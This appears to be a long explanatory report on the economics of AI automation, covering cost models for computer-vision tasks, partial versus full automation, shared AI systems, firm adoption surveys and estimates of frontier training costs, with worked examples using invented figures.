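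At 2023 costs, 23% of vision work, measured by pay, was worth automating. Vision tasks made up only 1.6% of all pay in businesses outside farming, so the part worth automating was 0.4% of the total. About 36% of jobs included at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8% included one worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

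Changing one cost assumption at a time raised the 23% to at most 33%. In a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose to 49%. The rest was still not worth automating because many firms do so little of each task that even a cheap system costs too much.

The estimate is less certain for tasks that demand high accuracy. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, but the cost model had no data from systems that good, so the team had to extrapolate. The engineering costs also come from a single project, which forecast time series instead of interpreting images.

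### Choosing how much to automate

Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems that replace a person on the whole task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, models a firm that chooses how accurate its system should be, and therefore how much of the task to automate. For example, a hospital could use AI to separate normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the detailed diagnosis to radiologists.

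The cost of doing the task with an AI system is

total cost = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + K

W is what the task costs when people do all of it. δ is the share of the work that AI could in principle take over, and r is the fraction of that share the system actually saves. K is the cost of the system, which rises with its accuracy and with the number of decisions it makes. The term in brackets is the share of the labor that remains. The firm's net gain from automating is therefore δrW − K.

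Suppose the automatable part of a task (δW) costs $60,000 a year, and a firm can choose among three systems with invented prices.

| Share of automatable work saved | Labor saved per year | System cost per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 80% | $48,000 | $25,000 | $23,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $90,000 | −$30,000 |

The firm should choose the 80% system. Going from 50% to 80% saves an additional $18,000 of labor and costs an additional $15,000, while going from 80% to 100% saves only $12,000 more and costs $65,000 more. A firm that considered only full automation would decide not to automate the task and miss a gain of $23,000 a year.

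The best choice depends on the amount of work. If each of the three systems costs the same no matter how much the firm uses it, the best choices are as follows.

| Annual cost of the automatable work | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below $20,000 | No automation |
| $20,000 to $50,000 | Save 50% |
| $50,000 to $325,000 | Save 80% |
| Above $325,000 | Save 100% |

### What higher accuracy costs

Li and colleagues split the cost of a system into four parts:

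K = c_F + c_D × D + c_T × M × T + c_I × I

In this formula, D is the number of training images, M is the number of parameters, T is the number of training steps, and I is the computing time for inference. The fixed cost, c_F, covers the engineers who build and maintain the system and is about $3.5 million over five years. The other constants are the prices of labeled images, training, and inference. For vision systems, inference is a small part of the total cost.

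To find out how much data and training a given accuracy takes, the team fitted a scaling law for fine-tuning:

L = e^k × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

This resembles the Chinchilla formula, with an extra term for the length of training. The constants depend on the number of classes, the possible answers the model has to tell apart. The team started with a vision model pretrained on 500 kinds of object and fine-tuned it to recognize others. They varied the number of classes from 2 to 500, the number of images per class from 13 to 1,300, and the model's size from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. These 80 combinations gave 4,000 observations. The team held back a fifth of them to test the fitted law, which explained 96% of the variation in that fifth.

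The next table shows the share of labor that two set-ups would save according to the fitted law, counting perfect classification as 100%. The small set-up uses 25,000 images, 200,000 training steps and 250,000 parameters. The medium one uses 100,000 images, a million steps and 5 million parameters.

| Task | Small set-up | Medium set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between 2 classes | 80% | 91% |
| Choosing among 500 classes | 35% | 75% |

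The medium set-up needs four times the images and 100 times the training computation. It saves only another 11% of the labor on the two-class task but another 40% on the 500-class task, so a firm with a complicated task may have to spend heavily before the system is much use. Most of the vision tasks in the study had fewer than ten classes.

The law is less reliable outside the range of the experiments. The fitted floor, G, is −0.30, so with enough data, training and parameters the formula would give a loss below zero, which is impossible. At that extreme, it would underestimate the cost of near-perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues say the law describes only the conditions they tested.

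### From accuracy to saved labor

A firm also needs to know how much working time a given accuracy saves. Li and colleagues measure the work in a task by its entropy, the uncertainty that someone has to remove to reach an answer:

H_task = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each possible answer before anyone looks at the image. With equally likely answers, the entropy is 0.69 for two classes and 6.21 for 500. The AI system removes part of this uncertainty and a person removes more, until the result is as accurate as the job requires. The share of labor saved is

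r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_AI is the system's loss and H_req is the loss that corresponds to the required accuracy. If the system meets the requirement by itself, r is 1 and automation is full.

Suppose a worker sorts returned parts into eight equally common types. The entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the required loss is 0.20 and the system's loss is 0.60, the system removes 1.48 of the required 1.88 nats, which saves 79% of the labor. To save 90%, the firm would need a system with a loss of 0.39.

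Li and colleagues base the required accuracy on a survey question about how often employees make mistakes on the task, so the system has to match an ordinary worker. When a task combines many judgments, each one has to be much more accurate than the task as a whole. A truck driver's vehicle inspection, for example, involves about 20 yes-or-no checks, such as whether there is enough oil. If drivers make a mistake in 5% of inspections, the system can get each check wrong only about 0.25% of the time. Li and colleagues also assume that each check needs its own model and data.

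Laboratory experiments give some support to measuring work by entropy. In the early 1950s, Hick and Hyman found that people's reaction times rise in proportion to the entropy of a choice, and later researchers found similar effects in reading. Most of these experiments involved decisions made in seconds or less, so they are weaker evidence about an inspection that takes an hour.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a person can continue from where the system stopped. This is reasonable if the system narrows eight types of part down to two. But if it gives a single answer that is right 95% of the time, with no sign of which answers are wrong, the worker may have to check every part. The saving then depends on how much faster checking is than sorting. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing AI predictions to radiologists did not always make their diagnoses more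 accurate. Later work by some of the same researchers recommends letting AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving people the uncertain ones. A firm that can divide the work this way is more likely to get the saving the formula predicts.

### Why the estimate fell from 23% to 11%

Li and colleagues applied their model to the same 420 vision tasks, which belong to 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work and averaged about ten answers per task. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgments each task involved, how many classes each judgment had and how much of the task was visual. Five researchers then checked the estimates.

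If each firm built its own systems, automation would save 10.8% of the pay for the visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, but the few that would are large enough to account for a substantial share of pay.

The two studies make different assumptions about costs and requirements. If their assumptions were the same, one would expect the model to give a figure higher than 23%, because it allows partial as well as full automation.

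| Assumption | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost over five years | $2.9 million | $3.5 million |
| Rounds of training during development | 1 | 1,000 |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Models needed | One per task | One per visual judgment within a task |
| Labor the system can replace | The whole task | Only the visual part |
| Required accuracy | Enough for a worker to count as fit | What workers typically achieve |

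All six differences make automation less attractive in the later study. The retraining assumption alone has a large effect, because both studies assume the firm collects new data each time it retrains. Over five years, the firm spends about 28 times the initial cost of its data in the later study, compared with 5.5 times in the earlier one. Svanberg and colleagues found that their result was most sensitive to accuracy, data costs and engineering costs, and Li and colleagues assume more demanding values for all three.

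The drop from 23% to 11% is therefore not evidence that automation became less attractive between the two studies. Comparing the 23% with the 2.4% for full automation is also misleading, because some tasks for which partial automation is best would still be worth automating fully if partial automation were not an option.

The best degree of automation varies widely between occupations. If the firms in each industry shared their systems, automation could save airport security screeners 24% of their working time, almost all of it through full automation, because their visual tasks are fairly simple, with at most 15 classes. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks, but each task has about 250 classes, so automation would be only partial and would save 5.9% of their time.

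### Whether falling costs end partial automation

Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. The last gains in accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones, and the researchers expect this difference to remain as AI gets cheaper. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass quotes Li's co-author Martin Fleming, who calls partial automation "pervasive" and says that full automation suits relatively few tasks.

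The results for individual firms support this view, since partial automation provides more than three-quarters of the savings. But the same model gives the opposite result if one system for each task serves the whole US economy. Tasks that account for 99.6% of the pay for visual work would then be worth automating, and full automation would account for 95.8%.

Falling costs have much the same effect as greater scale. In the invented example, full automation is best for a firm whose automatable work costs more than $325,000 a year, 5.4 times the original $60,000. It also becomes best for the original firm if the price of every system falls by a factor of 5.4. The full system would still cost 3.6 times as much as the 80% system, but the difference would shrink from $65,000 to $12,000, which is what the firm would save in wages by choosing the full system over the 80% one. This would take 16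 years if prices fall 10% a year, or about two and a half if they halve every year.

Partial automation can still last if some costs stop falling. If more than $12,000 of the extra $65,000 pays people to label images, and labeling never gets cheaper, full automation will never be worth its extra cost to this firm.

Svanberg and colleagues expect the slowest-falling costs to determine how quickly the total cost falls, and they are less sure of future declines in data and engineering costs than in computing costs. In their simulation, if the cost of the whole system falls 50% a year, tasks that account for half of the wages paid for vision work are worth automating by 2026, though some tasks are still not worth automating in 2042. If it falls 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Roodman measured much faster price declines, but only for running general models on benchmarks, so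 a firm's total costs may not fall as quickly.

### Models that need no fine-tuning

General models weaken the argument for partial automation more than falling costs do. Li and colleagues assume that a firm pays a steeply rising price for each gain in accuracy. But a firm that uses a general model without fine-tuning pays for each use and gets the accuracy the developer has already achieved. The developer still faces diminishing returns, but it spreads the cost over all its customers.

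Svanberg and colleagues reply that their estimates already start from a general model, and that many firms will still have to adapt it. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and AI developers are unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts. Svanberg and colleagues also expected rising training costs to slow the improvement of general models. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that very large models would easily automate tasks of reasonable complexity in full, but they exclude such models because they study fine-tuning for specific tasks, most of which are simple.

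The reply is weaker for language tasks because, as Svanberg and colleagues note, language models carry over to new settings better than vision models, and firms often have plenty of text for fine-tuning. They leave open how many language tasks need no fine-tuning at all.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models about 12,000 examples of text-based work from O*NET, and people with relevant experience graded the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers scored at least 7. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Answers that scored 4 to 6 were useful but needed editing, so they correspond to partial automation.

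The test was easier than real work in one important way, because the prompt contained all the information the model needed. In a workplace, somebody has to find that information and connect the model to the firm's files and software. Krass reports that Neil Thompson, an author of all three studies, calls this the "last mile problem".

These connection costs can stop a small firm from automating a task at all, but they give a large firm little reason to stop at 80%. Once the firm has connected a model to its files, it can switch to a more accurate model without paying for most of that work again. For firms that use general models, the case for partial automation therefore depends more on the cost of mistakes than on the cost of accuracy.

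### Work that AI does better than people

Both cost studies assume that AI work is worth no more than human work of the required accuracy. If a system makes fewer mistakes than people, the firm gains more than the wages it saves. In the invented example, the full system becomes the best choice if its better quality is worth more than $53,000 a year, because that turns a $30,000 loss into a gain of more than $23,000.

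In response, both studies argue that a system as good as a worker should become affordable before a better one does, because higher accuracy costs so much more. If so, their models would still predict the timing of automation correctly. Svanberg and colleagues also found that doubling the value of the AI's work raised their estimate only from 23% to 30%.

This is a good answer for a firm that pays for its own fine-tuning. It is less convincing for general models, because the first one a firm can afford may already be better than its workers at some tasks. Higher quality can also reverse the usual advice to leave the remaining work to people, because a person who corrects a more accurate system will introduce some mistakes.

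### Redesigning jobs around AI

The cost studies also assume that jobs stay the same and count every saved hour as saved pay. But automating 80% of a task that takes four hours a week frees only 3.2 hours, and the firm benefits only if the employee has other useful work to do. Over time, the firm can combine the remaining work of several employees into one job, which makes the studies' estimates more realistic.

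A firm can also change which steps a person checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a series of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, and a person checks only the result of the last one. Adding a step to the chain therefore takes no extra checking time, but it makes failure more likely.

Suppose a task has three consecutive steps that take a person 30, 20 and 30 minutes, or 80 minutes in total. AI gets each step right 90% of the time at negligible cost. A person needs 20 minutes to check the AI's work, and the AI tries again after every failure. If the person checks each step separately, they spend an average of 20/0.9, or about 22, minutes per step. A firm that considers each step alone should therefore automate the first and third steps and leave the middle one to the person, who then spends 64 minutes on the whole task. If AI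 does all three steps with one check at the end, it succeeds 73% of the time, and the person spends an average of only 27 minutes. The firm should therefore automate the middle step too, even though automating that step alone would take more of the person's time than doing it by hand.

In this example, a slightly better model can change the best choice. If the AI gets each step right 60% of the time, the firm should not use it, because even the best way of using it takes longer than doing the work by hand. At 65%, the full chain takes 73 minutes and is the best option. A firm that tests AI one step at a time can miss this change, because at 65% each step, considered alone, is still slightly faster by hand.

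Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with their model in data on how people use AI. The steps people give to AI tend to be consecutive, and people are more likely to use AI for a kind of step if they also use it for neighboring steps. These findings are correlations. The team used a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but got similar results with sequences recorded by practitioners.

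Whether the chain counts as partial or full automation depends on where one draws the boundaries of a task. AI does the first two steps without supervision, but a person still checks the final result. The model therefore supports the view that people will keep a role, but not that they will keep a share of each task. It also makes no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

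### Evidence from the use of language models

People still work alongside language models. Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 as collaborative and 45% as automated. Automation had previously been more common. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that collaboration had risen slightly again in February 2026. However, Anthropic found that automated use remained dominant among businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

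How much people delegate to a model appears to depend heavily on the product they use to reach it. Anthropic (2026) compared its chat and office tools with Claude Code, which works more independently. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in the chat and office tools but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users also delegated more when the underlying model was the same. Much of the collaboration in chat may therefore reflect the product's design and its users' habits rather than a limit on what the model can do.

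Users and Claude collaborated more intensively on better-paid work. In conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in conversations about tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. This fits the idea that people stay involved where the work is valuable. But all these figures describe conversations with one company's products and do not show whether users chose the cheapest arrangement.

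Mertens and colleagues' projections suggest that partial automation will remain common for several years. Frontier models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will do acceptable work 88% to 97% of the time on most of the tasks studied by 2030, and could match the quality of an average worker almost every time by 2035. The team considers this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

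A firm saves money by no longer checking a model's work once the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a mistake is less than the cost of a check, which can happen before the results are near-perfect. If a check costs $5 and catches every mistake, the firm should stop checking at a 70% success rate only if a mistake costs less than about $17. The limit rises to $100 at a 95% success rate and $500 at 99%. Full automation should therefore come first in work where mistakes cost little, such as sorting routine messages. People should keep checking work such as contracts and diagnoses for much longer, even if the same model does all these tasks equally well.

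## Choosing between building a system and buying a shared one

Suppose a system costs $88,000 a year to develop and maintain, plus $2,000 a year to run for each firm that uses it. A firm that would save $5,000 a year in wages can't justify paying $90,000 for its own. But if 100 such firms share the system, each pays $2,880 a year ($880 for development and maintenance and $2,000 for running it) and saves a net $2,120.

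If n firms share a system with a fixed cost of F and a running cost of c per firm, each firm pays F/n + c. If each firm also saves s in wages, the shared system saves it money when n is greater than F/(s − c), which in this case means at least 30 firms.

| Firms sharing the system | Fixed cost per firm | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $88,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 | $8,800 | $10,800 |
| 30 | $2,933 | $4,933 |
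| 100 | $880 | $2,880 |
| 1,000 | $88 | $2,088 |

Once a few hundred firms share the system, adding more hardly changes the price. A firm that would save less than $2,000 should not join, no matter how many others do.

Sharing systems also raises the estimate for the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues arrived at their figure of 23% of the pay for vision work by assuming that each firm pays for its own systems. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by some of the same researchers, estimates that the share would rise to as much as 88% if providers served whole industries at competitive prices.

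Competitive prices may be hard to get. If two providers each developed the system in the example and split the 100 firms between them, the cost per firm would rise to $3,760. One provider can therefore serve the market more cheaply than two, a situation economists call a natural monopoly. But a provider without rivals could charge $4,900, which would leave each firm a gain of only $100 and give the provider a profit of $202,000. Brookings expects AI platforms to consolidate in this way as they gather customers and data, and argues that regulators will have to act.

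### How scale affects which tasks firms automate

Economists have usually compared machines with people by the cost of each unit of work. With AI, a firm may also have to pay for training, a cost that doesn't depend on how much work the system does. Suppose a person costs $1 per item on each of two tasks, and an AI system for either task has a fixed cost of $20,000 a year. On the first task, AI costs an additional 10 cents per item, and the firm has 5,000 items a year. On the second, it costs an additional 50 cents per item, and the firm has 100,000 items a year. Before the fixed cost, AI saves more per item on the first task, but automating that task would cost $20,500 a year and save only $5,000 in wages. Automating the second would cost $70,000 and save $100,000.

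*AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, latest draft October 2026) builds a general theory of automation on such fixed costs and applies it to computer vision. The team first fitted a scaling law to experiments in fine-tuning vision models. They used this law, which gives the computation needed to reach a given performance, to work out the fixed cost of training and the marginal cost of inference. They used a language model to estimate how complex each vision task is and how many errors it can tolerate. An earlier draft covered 1,920 tasks, according to a summary on OxTalks, a listing of talks at Oxford.

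The team then calibrated the theory to the share of US firms that used computer vision in 2023 and projected adoption forward using recent estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper. They project that by 2035, 23% of firms will use AI for vision tasks. These firms will be 2.6 times the size of the average firm and employ 60% of workers, according to the projection. The 60% includes everyone who works at an adopting firm, even people whose jobs have nothing to do with images, so it is not a forecast of how many jobs AI will replace. The 23% of firms is unrelated to Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, which is a share of pay.

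Scale accounts for about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage over people across tasks. A firm that compared only the cost per item would therefore miss most of what makes one vision task better suited to AI than another.

The projected effect on workers changes over time and depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from labor to AI when AI gets cheaper. Suppose labor makes up 90% of the cost of some tasks and AI makes up 10%. If the elasticity is 1.5, halving the price of AI lowers labor's share to 86%, because firms buy so much more AI that they spend more on it in total. If the elasticity then drops to 0.5, a second halving brings labor's share back to 90%. Lashkari and colleagues project a similar fall and recovery, with an elasticity that starts above one and ends below it. One reason to expect this is that firms eventually run out of tasks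 to automate, so cheaper AI replaces fewer people. In their March 2026 draft, real wages rise throughout, even while labor's share of income falls.

Some of the results have changed substantially between drafts. The share of variation explained by scale fell from roughly three-quarters in March to 63% by the May 2026 draft. The projected gain in output by 2075 was about 18% in the draft that OxTalks summarizes and 7% in March. The adoption figures for 2035 stayed the same from March to October, so they seem less sensitive to the revisions than the long-run effects on output.

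The adoption forecast depends on the language model's ratings, which may be wrong in ways that a survey of workers, like Li and colleagues', would reveal. Adoption will also probably be slower than the team projects if engineering and data stay expensive, because cheaper computing lowers only part of the fixed cost. But small firms could adopt AI sooner if providers share systems among many firms.

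### Customization costs

The "last mile" work of adapting a general model to a firm adds to the fixed cost. Thompson, one of Lashkari's co-authors, makes this point in MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment*, and it is the main subject of the Brookings article. Some vision tasks would not justify even a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing $100 million. Even a firm with more than a million workers is too small to automate the last 15% of its vision work profitably. For each additional percentage point of vision work to become worth automating, costs have to fall by roughly the same factor.

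MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that wants a customer service chatbot. To run its own system, the bank has to fine-tune a model on private data and buy computers before it knows how many customers will use the chatbot. If it buys too few, customers wait, and if it buys too many, machines sit idle. Rebekah Dix and colleagues show that renting computers in the cloud solves this problem by turning a fixed cost into one that varies with use.

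Paying for access to a general model can also remove most of the training cost. Instead of fine-tuning, the bank can put its rules and the customer's records into the prompt. If this adds 5,000 tokens to each request, a million requests would cost an extra $700 at the earlier invented price of 14 cents per million tokens. Even at 100 times that price, the extra tokens would cost less than many fine-tuning projects.

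The bank still has to connect the model to its account software, decide what the model may change, and test the result. It also has to find the right records and keep them accurate, which can be a large job if they are spread over several old systems. If the law or the bank's policy forbids sending some records to an outside company, the bank may need to run an open-weight model on computers it controls and pay for more of the system itself.

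A bank that buys a model still bears the cost of the model's mistakes unless the seller agrees to share the liability. If one answer in 1,000 gives a customer the wrong interest rate and each such mistake costs the bank $200, the average cost is 20 cents per answer, far more than the tokens are likely to cost. Paying people to check every answer would cost more than the mistakes, since a 20-second check at $60 an hour costs 33 cents. Checking only the answers that mention an interest rate might be worthwhile.

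### Prompting, fine-tuning, building or waiting

A firm can prompt a general model, fine-tune an open one, build its own or wait. The best choice depends mainly on how much work it has. Suppose a person costs $4 for each document a firm processes. The AI systems have these invented costs:

| System | Fixed cost per year | Model use per document | Checking per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, prompted | $20,000 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
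| Open model, fine-tuned | $100,000 | $0.02 | $0.48 |
| Own model | $3,000,000 | $0.01 | $0.29 |

The fine-tuned model needs less checking because it makes fewer mistakes on these documents. Its fixed costs are $20,000 a year for connection and maintenance, the same as for the general model, plus $240,000 for fine-tuning, spread over three years. The total yearly costs are as follows.

| Documents per year | People | General model | Fine-tuned model | Own model |
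|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $102,500 | $3.0 million |
| 50,000 | $200,000 | $70,000 | $125,000 | $3.0 million |
| 500,000 | $2 million | $520,000 | $350,000 | $3.2 million |
| 20 million | $80 million | $20.0 million | $10.1 million | $9.0 million |

Prompting a general model becomes cheaper than using people at about 6,700 documents a year, fine-tuning becomes cheaper than prompting at 160,000, and building a system becomes cheaper than fine-tuning at 14.5 million. All three systems can do the work at any volume, but a firm with 5,000 documents a year has no reason to use them because people are cheaper. Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, and that showing AI can do the job is not enough.

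Prompting a general model is usually the sensible first step because the firm commits little money and learns how often the model makes mistakes. But changing suppliers later may be harder than it looks. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models easily. MIT FutureTech reports that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, many users switched to it from Anthropic's previous model, but few switched from other companies' models. Customers may have built their software around one model, or they may have found that different models suit different work. A firm can stay ready to switch by saving a set of test documents and occasionally running them on rival models.

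Fine-tuning suits a firm with a large volume of specialized work or with data that has to stay on its own computers, but a better general model can make the investment obsolete. A firm with 200,000 documents a year saves $100,000 a year in running costs by fine-tuning and recovers the $240,000 investment in 2.4 years. If a new general model matches the fine-tuned one's accuracy after a year, most of that money is lost. Checking then costs 48 cents per document with either model, and the remaining difference of 8 cents would justify a new round of fine-tuning only above a million documents a year. Cheaper tokens have a much smaller effect. If both models became ten times cheaper to use and their accuracy stayed the same, the break-even point would rise only from 160,000 documents a year to about 187,000.

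Few firms have enough work to justify building a system. Brookings cites a study by Bessen and Wang in which just 250 firms accounted for 85% of US private spending on software developed in-house from 2009 to 2018. Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli compared French firms that develop AI themselves with firms that buy it. According to MIT FutureTech, the developers tended to be larger and newer, owned more information technology and saw a productivity gain from AI. This is some evidence that building can repay its higher fixed cost. But firms with skilled staff and good data are more likely to build and to succeed, so a firm that lacks them is less likely to see the same gain. Developing AI in-house can also mean adapting an existing model, which is much cheaper than pretraining one.

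Waiting makes sense if no system is yet cheaper than people, or if a large investment could soon be obsolete. But better models alone will not make a system cheaper than people for the firm with 5,000 documents. If the general model became as accurate as the fine-tuned one, the firm's yearly cost would fall from $25,000 to $22,900, still more than the $20,000 it pays people. Most of that cost is the $20,000 for connecting and maintaining the system. A supplier of accounting software could do that work once for thousands of customers. If it charged this firm $5,000 a year, the total with today's model would be $10,000, half of what the firm pays people.

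In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a shared system that a leading Chinese e-commerce platform introduced in 2024. The platform built generative AI into the software that sellers already used to run their shops. It developed the models centrally with data from all its sellers, so a small shop did not have to connect or train anything. The team matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared changes in their sales. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through a 47% increase in orders. The smallest firms gained the most in proportion to their size. Staff also spent less time on each order.

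The sellers chose whether to adopt, and the ambitious ones might have grown faster anyway. A second statistical method, designed for this problem, confirmed the result. The size of the effect may still be specific to online retail, where a better product description can bring in customers immediately. The evidence is stronger for the general claim that small firms can gain more than large ones when somebody else pays the fixed cost.

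### Adoption by firm size

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function instead, and the measured rate rose almost at once to between 17% and 18%, mostly because of the new wording. Use then grew to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

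*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the figures down by firm size, averaging the six surveys up to October 4.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

(Later figures may not be comparable, because on October 19 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order.)

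Large firms use AI more, as Lashkari and colleagues' theory predicts, but below 50 employees size makes almost no difference. Firms with one to four employees use AI about as often as firms with 20 to 49, although they have far fewer employees over whom to spread a fixed cost. Cheap subscriptions are a likely explanation, since even one person's work can cover a small monthly fee.

Employment figures also suggest that scale matters less for AI in general than the theory predicts for computer vision. A Census paper found that 18% of firms, with 32% of employment, used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Those firms were about 1.8 times the average size, compared with 2.6 times in the projection for 2035. An earlier study that Brookings cites found that fewer than 6% of firms, with 18% of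 employment, used AI, so those firms were more than three times the average size. The surveys define AI differently, but a fall in the relative size of users is what one would expect if subscriptions have lowered the fixed cost.

None of these figures directly tests the 2035 projection. The Census rate of 24.6% is already above the projected 23%, but it includes any use of any kind of AI, even one employee drafting an email with a chatbot, while the projection covers vision tasks that firms hand over to AI. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the answers were similar for firms of every size. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69%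 of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in Ramp's corporate spending records paid for AI in September 2026. The records cover only Ramp's customers and omit free tools and AI built into other software, so they may undercount small firms that use AI in those ways. Small firms lag in these data too, but industry matters much more than size. Adoption is highest in information, which includes software and publishing, followed by finance, and lowest in construction and in hotels and restaurants. A ten-person software company may therefore have more use for a general model than a much larger restaurant chain.

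## Estimating what a frontier system costs and who can pay for it

A shared system is cheap for each firm that uses it, but its developer has to pay for it before it has any customers. An outsider can use three numbers to estimate the cost of the final training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. That run is only a small part of the developer's total spending, all of which has to be earned back before customers switch to a better model.

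### The cost of one training run

The cost of a run is

cost = operations / (effective speed × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The effective speed is the number of operations a chip actually performs each second during training. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large run might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 69 million chip-hours, which is 116 days on 25,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, or $1.39 per 10¹⁸ operations, not far from the invented price of one dollar in earlier examples.

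Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It also estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, enough to finish the run in about two days. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If such a center matches Colossus 2 in capacity and lasts five years, an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs its owner about 65 cents, and the run costs $45 million. The last two figures exclude interest and idle time.

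By contrast, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the start-up Magic, puts the cost of a run with about half of GPT-3's compute at roughly $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the cost of a run ten times larger at about $4 million.

| Basis of the price | Cost of 10¹⁸ operations | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Renting H100s at $2 an hour | $1.39 | $139 million |
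| Owning a 2026 data center for five years | $0.45 | $45 million |
| Magic's reported costs | $2.50 to $3.20 | $250 million to $320 million |

Magic's dollar figures are rounded, and they may reflect a cloud company's profit or a lower effective speed. Even so, someone who knows exactly how many operations a run took could still estimate a cost several times too high or too low. The number format adds to the uncertainty. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

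There is one public check on the method. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At the H100 rental price, $30 million buys 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

### From one run to the whole bill

The next table adds the other costs of developing a model. All the figures except those in the first line are invented. The reinforcement learning line assumes as much compute as pretraining, the ratio that xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4.

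| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations | $140 million |
| Reinforcement learning | $140 million |
| Abandoned runs | $70 million |
| Experiments | $700 million |
| Data | $150 million |
| 1,000 staff at $600,000 each | $600 million |
| Total | $1.8 billion |

The final pretraining run makes up 8% of this total. If the experiments cost only $70 million, the run's share would still be just 12%, because staff and data would cost far more than the run.

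Company accounts show how much compute goes to research and development, though they don't list individual training runs. Epoch AI compiled the figures below from the share prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from less certain press reports about Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
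| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% of expenses | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other costs | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third went to serving customers, and most went to research and development, which therefore took at least $4.45 billion. As a rough estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations at the H100 rental price would cost about 3% of that amount, and ten such runs would cost less than a third of it.

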